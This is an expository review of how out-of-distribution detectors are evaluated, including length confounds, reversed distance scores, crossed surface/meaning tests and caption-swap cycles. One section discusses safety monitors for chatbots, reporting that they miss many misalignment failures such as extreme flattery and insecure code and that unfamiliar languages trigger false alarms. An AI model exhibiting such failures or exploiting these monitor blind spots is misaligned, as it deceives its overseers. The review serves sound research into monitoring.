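Developers train language models on text about nearly every topic, so few topics are new to a model. Researchers who test OOD detection with these models therefore use a narrower reference distribution, usually a dataset for one task or a sample of normal traffic in one deployment. A recipe can be OOD for a chatbot that answers tax questions, even though the underlying model was pretrained on thousands of recipes.

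Under this definition, the model may handle an OOD input well. Test results also depend heavily on which two text collections researchers compare, because collections differ in length, format and tone as well as topic.

### Near-perfect detection in 2023

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, reported that a pretrained language model could detect text from other datasets almost perfectly without fine-tuning. They turned each text into a feature vector with RoBERTa and measured either its Mahalanobis distance from the reference texts or its distance to the nearest one. They used newsgroup posts as the reference and tested seven other datasets, including film reviews, image captions and requests to a digital assistant. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 1.000 on six of them and 0.990 on the seventh.

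An image caption differs from a newsgroup post in much more than its topic. Another test suggests that detection didn't need a new topic. It used IMDB film reviews as the reference and the much shorter film reviews in SST-2 as the OOD data. The AUROC was 0.996, which neither a new subject nor a new class can explain.

Detection was much worse when the new classes came from the same source. Uppaal and colleagues split a HuffPost news collection into two groups of categories and used one as the reference. The AUROC on the other group was 0.550 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.816 for the nearest-neighbour distance. The same collection had been perfectly detectable when the reference was newsgroup posts. RoBERTa's features evidently separated texts by source far better than by subject.

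In the pretrained model's features, each dataset formed a single cluster with its classes mixed together. Fine-tuning on class labels split that cluster by class, and the Mahalanobis distance then detected new HuffPost categories with an AUROC of 0.877. But fine-tuning also made other datasets harder to detect. Even with the best of three training methods, FPR@95 on RTE rose from 0% to 24.8%.

### Matching texts for length

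In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested how much of a detector's apparent success comes from text length. The main model was Qwen3-0.6B, with about 600 million parameters. In four tasks, the reference was normal text and the OOD data was toxic chatbot conversations, hateful tweets, spam text messages or jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a chatbot break its rules). The spam messages were on average 2.3 times as long as the normal ones.

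Saghir matched the texts by sorting them into bins by length, sampling equal numbers of normal and OOD texts from each bin, and skipping bins that contained only one kind. For example, suppose a detector uses only the length of a message as its anomaly score. On normal messages of 10, 20 and 30 tokens and spam messages of 20, 30 and 40 tokens, its AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Matching removes the 10-token normal message and the 40-token spam message, which have no counterparts of the same length, and the AUROC falls to 0.5.

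The table gives AUROCs before and after matching for two of the tasks.

| Score | Jailbreaks, all | Jailbreaks, matched | Spam, all | Spam, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-D²H | 0.836 | 0.455 | 0.919 | 0.530 |
| CED-1C | 0.839 | 0.626 | 0.890 | 0.828 |
| Input-TV | 0.300 | 0.533 | 0.528 | 0.805 |
| Trajectory radius | 0.765 | 0.850 | 0.828 | 0.848 |

Input-D²H combines how widely a text's tokens are spread in the model's features with how far their representation moves between layers. It was the best of the four detectors on spam before matching for length, but barely better than chance afterward. Input-TV measures how much a text's distance from the reference fluctuates between layers. Its AUROC on spam rose from 0.528 to 0.805 after matching, so the difference in length seems to have hidden a useful signal.

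Matching texts by length also changes which texts are in the test. In the analysis of trajectory radius, only 30% of the texts in the spam task remained after matching, and the removed texts may have differed from the rest in more than length. Saghir therefore presents the comparison as a check for sensitivity to length and sample composition, not as a measurement of the effect of length alone.

### A distance score that ranks texts backwards

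The trajectory radius is a Mahalanobis distance based on nine features that summarise how a text's representation changes from layer to layer, such as how sharply it changes direction. Saghir measured this distance from the average of 200 to 250 normal texts. On new, length-matched tweets, its AUROC was 0.444, so when a hateful tweet was paired with a normal one, the hateful tweet was closer to the average about 56% of the time.

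The features did contain some information about hatefulness. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples with the same nine features had an AUROC of 0.644 on the same tweets. For toxic conversations, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.656 and the distance had one of 0.457.

To see how this can happen, take a single feature Z. Let μ be its average in the reference data and ν its average in the group being tested. The deviation from the reference splits into two parts:

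Z − μ = (Z − ν) + (ν − μ)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the group gives

E[(Z − μ)²] = (ν − μ)² + Var(Z)

The cross term, 2(ν − μ) · E[Z − ν], is zero because deviations from a group's mean average to zero. The average squared distance from μ is therefore the squared distance from μ to the group's mean, ν, plus the spread around ν.

OOD texts can be closer to the reference average than normal texts are, on average, even when the centre of the OOD group is farther from it. Suppose the reference average is 0. Normal texts with a centre of 0 and a variance of 4 have an average squared distance of 0² + 4 = 4 from the reference. OOD texts with a centre of 1 and a variance of 1 have an average squared distance of 1² + 1 = 2.

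If both groups follow normal distributions, ranking texts by their distance from 0 gives an AUROC of about 0.41. Ranking them by Z itself gives about 0.67, because Z includes the direction of the difference, which is lost when only distance is used. This simple example resembles the pattern Saghir found in tweets.

With several features, the same identity is

E[q(Z)] = (ν − μ)ᵀ P (ν − μ) + tr(PC)

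Here q is the squared Mahalanobis distance, P is approximately the inverse of the reference data's covariance matrix, C is the group's own covariance matrix, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The table shows how much higher or lower each term was for OOD texts than for normal texts.

| OOD texts | Centre term | Spread term | Total | AUROC of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic conversations | +0.7 | −2.4 | −1.7 | 0.457 |
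| Hateful tweets | +0.4 | −2.1 | −1.7 | 0.444 |
| Jailbreaks | +4.1 | −1.1 | +3.0 | 0.657 |
| Spam | +5.1 | +4.3 | +9.4 | 0.742 |

Saghir then moved the OOD points towards or away from their own centre until they were as spread out as the in-distribution points. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 for hateful tweets but fell from 0.742 to 0.636 for spam, because spam had been more spread out than normal messages. This confirms that spread affects the ranking, but the adjustment isn't a usable remedy because it requires knowing which texts are OOD.

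Reversing the score has a similar problem. It would raise the AUROC for hateful tweets to 0.556 but lower it for spam to 0.258, so a developer would need labelled examples to know when to reverse the score.

### How general is the reversal?

Saghir fixed the features and the direction of the score in advance and found the same reversal in two further tests. The AUROC was 0.467 for toxic online comments and 0.435 for ironic tweets, and both 95% confidence intervals were entirely below 0.5. But the interval for toxic conversations ran from 0.374 to 0.540, so that reversal could be due to chance in the new sample.

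None of ten other evaluations showed a clear reversal. Five AUROCs were clearly above chance and five were inconclusive. The models had between 360 million and 4 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to today's largest models. Saghir also doesn't establish why some OOD texts are so tightly clustered. Hateful tweets may resemble each other more than ordinary tweets, which can be about anything, but differences in how people collected the texts could have the same effect.

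Other scores had different weaknesses. The next table compares three of them on length-matched texts from an earlier stage of the study.

| OOD texts | Perplexity | Nearest neighbours | Trajectory radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic conversations | 0.591 | 0.336 | 0.410 |
| Hateful tweets | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.398 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.760 | 0.684 | 0.847 |
| Spam | 0.298 | 0.925 | 0.867 |

When a spam message was paired with an ordinary text message, perplexity scored the spam as more normal in 70% of pairs. A plausible reason is that spam is formulaic, while messages between friends are full of abbreviations and private references. The nearest-neighbour score, which uses the model's final layer, detected spam very well but tended to score toxic conversations as more normal than non-toxic ones. Earlier work had found that perplexity and a classifier's confidence respond to different shifts, and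 here too the best score depended on the task.

Some scores can detect a new topic even when the texts are matched for length. After Saghir matched news articles by word count, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.904 with world news as the reference and sports news as OOD. It did much worse on finer distinctions, with 0.573 for new kinds of question from bank customers. It reached 0.668 on requests outside a digital assistant's intended scope, with in-scope requests as the reference. Uppaal and colleagues had detected out-of-scope requests from the same dataset perfectly, but they used newsgroup posts as the reference. The two studies used different models, but the choice of reference probably explains much of the gap.

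### Harmless conversations in Swahili

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether OOD scores help a safety classifier, a model that reads a chatbot's conversations and flags unsafe ones. Existing safety classifiers have such broad training data that it is hard to find a failure new to them, so the researchers trained their own on a restricted set of conversations. They then tested it on seven kinds of failure left out of training, such as extreme flattery and insecure computer code. They call this benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

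They added an OOD score to the classifier's score and chose its weight using only familiar kinds of conversation. The threshold flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. They also machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to measure false alarms. The results below are for Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters.

| Monitor | Average recall on unforeseen failures | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
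|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis distance improved recall by 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points with all six models tested. This is evidence that OOD scores can add something to a classifier trained on known failures. Feng and colleagues also checked that the failures overlapped with the training data in length and reading difficulty, so neither feature easily identifies them. But overlap is a weaker control than matching, and some difference in length could still affect the scores.

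The Swahili test is a nearly pure surface shift, because translating a safe conversation should leave it safe. The monitor that used Mahalanobis distance flagged almost all of the translated conversations but missed more than half of the real failures. It evidently responded more strongly to an unfamiliar language than to many kinds of unfamiliar misbehaviour.

Perplexity caused far fewer false alarms than the Mahalanobis distance, although the comparison isn't entirely fair because the two scores had different weights. It helped most when the wording was unusual throughout a reply. On extreme flattery, for example, it raised recall from 49.9% to 58.6%, while the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 53.8%.

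### Can developers train false alarms away?

Feng and colleagues argue that these false alarms are easy to remove. Once someone has verified that an unfamiliar kind of conversation is harmless, developers can add examples of it to the reference data. Adding 20 Swahili conversations reduced the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6% without lowering average recall. Feng and colleagues also say that some false alarms may be worth accepting if the monitor catches a catastrophic failure.

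How much work this approach takes depends on how many kinds of harmless novelty there are. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, of which 20,000 are harmless but unlike anything in the reference data. If the monitor flags 98.4% of them, it raises 19,680 false alarms, about twice as many as it raises on all the ordinary conversations. If all 20,000 are in Swahili, adding 20 examples reduces those alarms to about 1,520.

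But the 20,000 conversations might consist of 1,000 kinds with 20 conversations each. Someone would then have to recognise, check and add examples for every kind, and new kinds would keep appearing. Besides languages, they could include dialects, professional jargon, poems, unusual file formats and combinations of these. Feng and colleagues tested only one kind, so it isn't known how many others would trigger the detector as strongly or need as few examples.

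Recall stayed at 44.8%, but the benchmark has no unsafe conversations in Swahili. The added examples teach the detector to treat Swahili as normal, and the test doesn't show whether it can still distinguish harmful or otherwise unusual Swahili conversations from routine ones.

### Modelling typical safe text

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, propose relying on typicality alone. Their method, T3, learns what safe prompts look like and flags any prompt that differs from them, without training on harmful examples. In most tests, T3 learned from about 40,000 prompts from public collections of instructions and conversations for chatbots.

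T3 converts each prompt into feature vectors with three text models. For each model, it computes four numbers that describe how the prompt's neighbourhood overlaps with those of the safe prompts. Two depend on how many safe prompts' neighbourhoods contain the new prompt, and two on how many safe prompts lie within its own neighbourhood. A final model, fitted only to safe prompts, measures how unusual these 12 numbers are.

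The researchers then tested T3 on harmful prompts from five specialised domains without retraining it. One version had AUROCs between 0.967 for social media and 0.997 for human resources. With its threshold set to catch 95% of the harmful prompts, it flagged 12.1% of safe prompts for social media and 0.6% for human resources. Another version had an AUROC of 0.977 to 0.982 in each of 14 languages. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content affects the features in a similar way across domains and languages.

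These tests support that conclusion only weakly, because their safe prompts came from general collections and not from the same domains or languages as the harmful prompts. The human resources test contained harmful prompts about human resources but no harmless ones to match, so a detector that flagged everything about hiring and dismissal could have scored just as well. In the language test, the score for English was 0.980, so a foreign language can't be the whole explanation. But the harmful prompts still came from a different source than the safe ones. A test like the one with Swahili would be more informative.

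T3's results also varied with the form of the harmful text. One version had an AUROC of 0.99 on hateful tweets but only 0.58 on XSTest, a set of questions written for chatbots. The tweets look quite unlike the instructions in the reference data, but the XSTest questions closely resemble them.

Another concern is that the size of a new prompt's neighbourhood in T3 depends on how close the other *test* prompts are. In use, a prompt could therefore get a different score if it arrived with a different mix of other prompts. If the harmful prompts in a test resemble each other, their neighbourhoods are small and contain few safe prompts, so tight clustering can help T3, although it lowered Saghir's distance scores. Without the two numbers that depend on these neighbourhoods, T3 flagged 21% to 35% of safe texts on four datasets, compared with less than 2% for the full method.

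Two further tests used safe and harmful texts from the same source. The first used pairs of chatbot responses, one preferred by human raters and one rejected. T3 and every other method had an AUROC of about 0.5. Ganguly and colleagues blame the reference data, since many of the "safe" responses contained profanity and the two responses in a pair were often nearly identical. This objection is reasonable, so the test is weak evidence against T3.

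The second test was OR-Bench, which contains truly harmful prompts and harmless ones that chatbots often refuse because they sound dangerous. The researchers first refitted T3 to 3,500 of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. T3 then did well, with AUROCs of 0.911 and 0.934 for its two versions. At the threshold that caught 95% of the harmful prompts, they flagged 22% and 25% of the harmless ones. This supports the view that a suitable reference can reduce false alarms, provided developers already have examples of the harmless prompts they want to accept.

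## How can a detector be tested for sensitivity to meaning?

Translating safe conversations into Swahili tests how a detector responds when the surface of the text changes but its meaning doesn't. A detector that never flags anything would pass this test, so a full test also needs inputs with a familiar surface and a new meaning. Combining the two changes gives four groups of inputs, with a new surface, a new meaning, both, or neither.

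### A crossed test for a banking assistant

Suppose a bank's chatbot can make payments, report balances and block lost cards. The reference data for its OOD detector are customers' requests for these services, all in formal English. The bank wants the detector to flag requests for anything else so that staff can take over.

The developers set aside some supported requests that the detector hasn't seen and write a slang version of each, keeping the action, amount and recipient the same. They then write requests for unsupported services in the usual formal wording and make slang versions of those by the same rules.

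| | Familiar surface | New surface |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar meaning** | "Please transfer £50 to my sister." | "chuck my sis 50 quid pls" |
| **New meaning** | "Please invest £50 in government bonds." | "bung 50 quid in gov bonds pls" |

Real customers do write informally. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes an AI banking assistant in Malaysia that recognises "pay people I owe" as a payment request. The developers trained its request classifier on about 100,000 examples with typos, informal phrases and mixed languages. If a detector used those examples as its reference data, slang would not be an unfamiliar style of writing.

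The rewrites need checking because a careless paraphrase can change the meaning. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) provides a useful example from another field, in which language models turn operators' requests into precise targets for a computing service. The researchers rewrote 716 requests in three ways, including as a list with typos and shortcuts such as "pls". Automatic tests checked that each version kept the original numbers, units and other key terms, and a reviewer judged whether it kept the meaning. Every faulty request also had to keep its fault. The bank needs the same rule, so that a request it doesn't support is still unsupported after being rewritten in slang.

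The developers can now compare each of the three other groups with the formal, supported requests. These AUROCs are invented:

| Group compared with the reference | Surface detector | Meaning detector |
|---|---|---|
| Both new | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Surface only | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Meaning only | 0.56 | 0.95 |

A typical benchmark would compare the bank's requests with text from another source, such as chat messages about cooking. Both the meaning and the surface would then be new, and the two detectors would tie at 0.97. *COOkeD* (2025) points out that far-OOD image datasets likewise combine a semantic shift with a large surface shift, so either kind of detector could score high on them.

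Pooling the groups can hide a detector's weakness on inputs that are new only in meaning, because the AUROC for a mixture of OOD inputs is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts. If 90% of the OOD requests are new in both surface form and meaning and 10% only in meaning, the surface detector gets 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.56 = 0.93, which still looks excellent.

Two further comparisons show that the surface detector would serve the bank badly. If its scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every group, the AUROC between any two groups is Φ(z₁ − z₂), where each z is Φ⁻¹ of that group's AUROC against the reference. Among slang requests, the detector would then separate unsupported from supported ones with an AUROC of only Φ(1.88 − 1.64) = 0.59. A formal unsupported request would get a higher anomaly score than a supported slang request only Φ(0.15 − 1.64) = 7% of the time.

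The score alone can't show which kind of change caused an alarm. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proves that if different inputs can have the same score, then different populations can have exactly the same distribution of scores. The proof works by making some inputs more common and others with the same score rarer. For instance, if a payment request in slang and a formal request for bonds both score 7, replacing one with the other changes the population but not the scores.

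Jaziri and colleagues also tested this with CIFAR-10 as the reference and five kinds of OOD images, including flipped photos, butterflies and handwritten digits. The Mahalanobis distance detected them with an average AUROC of 0.84, but a small network correctly identified the kind of image from that distance only 50% of the time. Combining the scores of several detectors raised this to 71%, so different scores carry different information about the kind of shift.

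Parts of the crossed test are already in use. In one experiment, *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) requires a detector to accept photos of known classes from ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. In another, it compares 314 ImageNet classes in altered or unusual forms with the other 686 classes in ordinary photos, so the first group has a new surface and the second has a new meaning. Noda and colleagues' ImageNet-FS-X contains all four groups, but a single AUROC for the whole benchmark doesn't show how a detector did on each one.

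### Degrees of change

Both meaning and surface can change by degrees. "African bush elephant" is technically a new class for a network trained on "African elephant", but a gasket is much further from anything in the training data. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains of sand one can remove from a heap before it stops being a heap. The paper proposes measuring how far each image has shifted from the training data instead of deciding whether it is OOD.

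The IS-OOD ("incremental shift") benchmark uses ImageNet-1K as the reference. It sorts about 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K into 64 groups, one for each combination of eight levels of semantic shift and eight levels of surface shift.

CLIP acts as the "referee" that assigns these levels. It represents images and texts as vectors in the same space, and texts are easy to edit. Long and colleagues therefore wrote sets of three short texts, such as "a photo of a dog", "a sketch of a dog" and "a photo of a gasket". They trained a matrix to rotate the vectors so that the first half records content and the second half records style. For the first half, training minimises

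L = d(original, new style) − d(original, new content) + α

where d is the distance between two texts and α is a fixed margin. This pushes texts about the same object together, whatever the style, and pulls texts about different objects apart. The second half has the opposite goal. The researchers then applied the same matrix to images and measured how far each half was from the nearby ImageNet-1K images.

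The split works fairly well. CLIP labelled 67.5% of ordinary ImageNet photos correctly using only the content half, compared with 70.1% using the full vector. The style half alone gave 7.3%. Guessing would give 0.1%, so the style half still contains some information about content, although Long and colleagues consider 7.3% extremely low.

Real photos are spread very unevenly across the 64 groups because new content tends to come with a new appearance. The group with the lowest level of both shifts has 472,201 images. Only 898 images combine the highest semantic shift with the lowest surface shift, and none combine the lowest semantic shift with the highest surface shift. To fill the gaps, the researchers generated 5,000 images per group with SDXL-Turbo, a text-to-image model, by pairing ImageNet-21K labels with 51 styles, such as stained glass and papercut.

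They tested eight detection methods with a ResNet-50 classifier. The table shows how many points of AUROC each of six methods gained or lost, on average, for each additional level of shift.

| Method | Real photos, semantic | Real photos, surface | Generated images, semantic | Generated images, surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| KNN | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
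| Mahalanobis distance | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| ASH | +5.6 | −1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| RankFeat | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.9 | −1.0 |

Most methods do much better as the semantic shift grows. On real photos, their AUROC was nearly 40 points higher at the highest level of shift than at the lowest. GradNorm and RankFeat depended much less on semantic shift on these photos. GradNorm is based on the network's gradients, and RankFeat removes the strongest pattern from the network's features before scoring.

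Third, a large enough change of style can itself trigger some detectors. On real photos, surface shift generally made new classes harder to detect, perhaps because it obscured their content. But on the generated images, which had more extreme styles, five of the eight methods did better as the surface shift grew. For the Mahalanobis distance, one level of surface shift had slightly more effect than one level of semantic shift.

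These results seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, who found that detectors respond more to new styles than to new classes. But their tests compared new classes closely related to known ones with drastic changes of style, such as sketches. The real photos in IS-OOD include very distant classes but few unusual styles. Which change has more effect depends on how much of each the test contains, and one level of semantic shift may not be as large as one level of surface shift.

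The researchers assigned each generated image a level of semantic shift based on its text prompt, so an image that doesn't follow its prompt may be in the wrong group. Long and colleagues also suspect that classifiers can partly recognise generated images as generated, even when the content and style are familiar. This would raise the AUROC at low levels of semantic shift and make the detectors look less sensitive to meaning than they are.

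### Images that look alike but differ in meaning

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, generate images for two groups of the crossed test. The "Near OoD" images are meant to look like the training images but have a different meaning, while the "Shifted" images are meant to keep the same meaning but look different.

They used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. To this they added two further goals. The first concerns appearance, which they measured with LPIPS, a distance based on how differently two images activate a pretrained network. The second concerns meaning, which they measured by how much a group of classifiers disagree:

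I = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, which is zero when a prediction gives one class 100% and largest when all classes are equally likely. Suppose one classifier gives 100% to "cat" for an image and another gives 100% to "dog". Their average prediction is 50% for each label, which has an entropy of 0.69. Each separate prediction has an entropy of zero, so I = 0.69 − 0 = 0.69. If both classifiers give 50% to each label, then I = 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. The measure therefore captures disagreement between the classifiers, not uncertainty they share.

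For Near OoD images, the generator had to keep the LPIPS distance small and make the disagreement large. For Shifted images, it transformed real photos to make the distance large and keep the disagreement small. In a check on CIFAR-10, a separate set of classifiers mostly labelled the Shifted images correctly and the Near OoD images incorrectly.

The table shows AUROCs for one vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

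| Score | ImageNet-O | OpenImage-O | Textures | Near OoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 82.1% | 90.8% | 90.2% | 75.7% |
| Energy | 92.0% | 96.0% | 97.9% | 84.2% |
| Entropy of five networks' average prediction | 95.1% | 98.2% | 98.3% | 88.1% |

Every score performed worse on the Near OoD images than on these three standard datasets. A fourth dataset, Species, was harder still. This fits the suspicion that surface differences make the usual tests easier, but many of the generated images consist of patches from a known class in the wrong order, so nobody could say what they show. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that an OOD image needn't show a real object. That may be true for a general test of robustness, but an image without a recognisable meaning can't test whether a detector would notice a new species or a request for bonds.

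They also found that the methods ranked in broadly the same order on their images as on the standard datasets, and suggested that developers might not need real OOD data for testing. This agreement shows that the images are useful for predicting benchmark results, but it is weak evidence that the images test sensitivity to meaning, because methods may score well on the standard datasets by detecting surface differences.

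On the Shifted images, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 26% for the transformer in the table, compared with 4% on ordinary photos. The paper doesn't report how often detectors flag the Shifted images, a figure the crossed test requires.

Newer image generators could make better test images. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses a diffusion model to change the meaning of a training image while keeping the parts that don't determine its class, such as the background. These images are meant for training detectors, but the same kind of image would suit the test group in which only the meaning is new.

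### Whose idea of meaning?

All of these tests use a model to determine what counts as a change of meaning. Long and colleagues argue that CLIP is a fair standard because it was trained on a very wide range of images. They add that assigning levels automatically involves less personal bias than choosing images by hand, as was done for ImageNet-OOD.

But CLIP's broad training isn't specific to the developer's task. CLIP might place two types of tissue close together because their usual descriptions are similar, even though a pathologist must treat them differently. A language model used to compare banking requests might rate "send £50 to my sister" and "request £50 from my sister" as nearly the same, although the bank's chatbot supports only the first. The classifiers that Mukhoti and colleagues used capture a narrower range of meaning, because they were trained only to distinguish the training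 classes. If they all classify a new animal as the same known one, the measure treats their agreement as a sign that its meaning is familiar.

A test that uses a model to judge changes in meaning can also favour detectors that resemble that model. If a detector uses CLIP's features and the test uses CLIP to identify which images have changed in meaning, the detector and CLIP will tend to make the same mistakes, which the test won't reveal. Long and colleagues avoided the most direct version of this problem by testing detectors on a ResNet-50. They acknowledge that CLIP aligns text and images imperfectly, which affects the levels.

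Automatic referees are still needed despite this objection, since nobody could sort 11.6 million images by hand. But someone who knows the task should label a random sample from each group. If bank staff find, for example, that a fifth of the "unsupported" requests are in fact supported, the AUROC for that group needs correcting before it can be interpreted. Repeating the test with a second, unrelated referee would also show whether the ranking of detectors depends on the choice of referee.

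### Swapping the captions

Sometimes each part of an input is ordinary and only the combination is wrong. For example, a photo of a dog to the left of a bicycle and the caption "a bicycle to the left of a dog" are both ordinary, but the caption doesn't fit the photo. Zhou and Xiang (2026), in *Can the Parts Fool the Test?*, designed a test for such mismatches that doesn't need an outside judge to separate meaning from surface features. Many existing tests are easier than they look because the wrong captions differ from the right ones in length, style or how common their objects are.

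The new test, called a counterfactual pairing cycle, starts with two images, u₁ and u₂, and their correct captions, v₁ and v₂. Swapping the captions gives two new pairs. The researchers keep the set only if both swapped pairs are wrong. Let s(u,v) be a model's score for how well an image and a caption match. The contrast is

Δ = s(u₁,v₁) + s(u₂,v₂) − s(u₁,v₂) − s(u₂,v₁)

The model passes a set if Δ is positive, meaning it prefers the original pairs to the swapped ones. Cycle accuracy is the share of sets it passes, with a tie counting as half.

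Now suppose the model never checks whether the caption fits. It gives the image a score a(u), perhaps for sharpness, gives the caption a score b(v), perhaps for length, and adds them. The contrast becomes

Δ = [a(u₁) + b(v₁)] + [a(u₂) + b(v₂)] − [a(u₁) + b(v₂)] − [a(u₂) + b(v₁)] = 0

Each of the four terms appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. Every set is a tie, and cycle accuracy is exactly 0.5. This holds for any functions a and b, so the researchers don't have to know which cues a model might use. Matching texts for length, by contrast, removes only length as a cue.

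A simpler test might show one image with a right and a wrong caption. The contrast would be s(u₁,v₁) − s(u₁,v₂), in which a(u₁) cancels but b(v₁) − b(v₂) remains. A model that gave longer captions higher scores could do well if the right ones tended to be longer.

Zhou and Xiang prove a general rule about which comparisons are safe. Give each scored pair a weight w, positive if it should score high and negative if it should score low. For a score of the form a(u) + b(v), the weighted total is

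Σ w · [a(u) + b(v)] = Σᵤ d(u) · a(u) + Σᵥ d(v) · b(v)

where d(u) is the sum of the weights on all pairs that contain image u, and d(v) is the same for caption v. If all these sums are zero, the total is zero whatever a and b are. If the sum for some image isn't zero, then a score of 1 for that image and 0 for everything else gives a total other than zero, so the comparison is open to an image-only cue. The same argument works for captions. With two images and two captions, the only weights that satisfy the rule are +1 for the original pairs and −1 for the swapped ones, or a multiple of these.

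The researchers tested CLIP on COCO, a collection of photos in which people have marked each object's position, and generated captions from these positions. In the strictest tests, both objects in the swapped caption appear in the photo, so a missing object can't reveal the answer. The table shows cycle accuracy for CLIP's own matching score and for a score trained on its features.

| Relation | CLIP | Trained score |
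|---|---|---|
| Left or right, first test | 0.511 | 0.490 |
| Left or right, second test | 0.536 | 0.505 |
| Above or below | 0.527 | 0.659 |
| Different relations between the same kinds of object | 0.495 | 0.599 |
| Relative size | 0.763 | 0.787 |

CLIP scored at least 0.997 on coarse tests of whether a caption belonged to a photo, but it was close to chance at telling left from right. It was much better at judging which object looks larger. The tests used one of the smaller original CLIP models, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

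The trained score has the form s(u,v) = φ(u)ᵀ M ψ(v), where φ(u) and ψ(v) are CLIP's features for the image and the caption, and M is a learned matrix. Its contrast simplifies to

Δ = [φ(u₁) − φ(u₂)]ᵀ M [ψ(v₁) − ψ(v₂)]

If the features of the two photos don't differ in any way related to left and right, no choice of M can help. Accuracy on the second left-right test stayed at about 0.51 when M could use up to 64 directions instead of one. These features therefore either lack the relevant information or contain it in a form that such a score can't use.

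A training experiment by Zhou and Xiang shows how misleading an ordinary test can be. They trained a model to tell correct photo-caption pairs from wrong ones, but the "wrong" pairs in the training data were photos with their correct captions, preceded by a sentence that called them negative examples. The validation set contained the same sentence, and the model's AUROC on it was 0.9998. A classifier that saw only the text scored 1.0. On pairing cycles without that sentence, the model's accuracy was 0.882, compared with 0.927 for a model trained directly on cycles.

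The two models also had different training objectives and validation tests, as the researchers acknowledge, so the gain of 0.045 doesn't measure the harm done by the marker. A third model, trained on the cycles with the standard objective, reached only 0.885. This suggests that most of the gain came from the new objective rather than from replacing the marked captions with ones that really didn't fit.

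The proof covers only cues that the photo and caption contribute separately. Suppose a photo of the sea has a caption about a surfboard, and a photo of snow has a caption about skis. A model can pass the test by associating surfboards with the sea and skis with snow, without detecting either object. This association depends on the combination of photo and caption, so it doesn't cancel. Quirks of the caption templates or the rules for labelling relations can also fail to cancel. High cycle accuracy therefore shows that the model responds to the pairing, but it doesn't establish that the model recognizes the relation.

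The sum can also hide an error. If the original pairs score 10 and 2 and the swapped pairs score 5 and 6, the contrast is 12 − 11 = 1. The model passes even though it scores the second photo higher with the wrong caption (6) than with the right one (2).

The design could work for other two-part inputs, such as a question and an answer. It can't replace the crossed test for the bank, because a single request doesn't have two parts to swap.

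### How much of the benchmark can a classifier solve without reading?

Before running a detector, researchers can check the test data with a surface probe, a simple classifier trained only on features that contain no content, such as length and punctuation. If the probe separates the groups nearly as well as the detectors do, the detectors' success is no evidence that they respond to meaning. Yang and colleagues' check with untrained networks served a similar purpose for images.

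Two audits from 2026 used surface probes on other kinds of benchmark, and their method can be applied directly to out-of-distribution detection benchmarks. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) examined ten sets of scientific texts used to test whether a detector can distinguish human from AI writing. Its probe used 27 features, including word length, capital letters and line breaks, but not the words themselves. The probe's F1, averaged over the two classes, ranged from 0.833 to 0.997.

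On three sets of preprint abstracts, a probe that used only four formatting features distinguished human from AI text with an AUROC of 0.943 to 0.997. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, about every 76 characters, while the AI abstracts were mostly single blocks of text. In one set, checking for a double space was 99% accurate. The best of three real detectors had an F1 of 0.868 on these abstracts, worse than the probe.

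After the researchers standardised the formatting, the probe's F1 fell to about 0.75 or below on the three sets but hardly changed on the other seven. On some of those seven, the main cue was average word length. Voznyuk and Grabovoy accept this as a real difference between human and AI writing, so it is a fair cue for their task, but it would be a surface feature in a test of whether a detector recognises unsupported banking requests. The probe's features, like the definition of semantic shift, therefore have to suit the task.

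A probe can show that a shortcut exists without showing that a detector uses it. To test this, Voznyuk and Grabovoy reformatted AI-written texts to match human ones without changing any words. As a control, they reformatted the same texts in the typical AI style. On the preprint abstracts, the human formatting reversed 42% to 58% of one public detector's correct decisions, beyond the effect of the control. Another detector, RADAR, gave almost the same average scores as before.

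One of the ten sets served as a control because its AI texts had the line breaks and its human texts didn't. The effect on the first detector reversed in that set, which is strong evidence that it was responding to the line breaks themselves.

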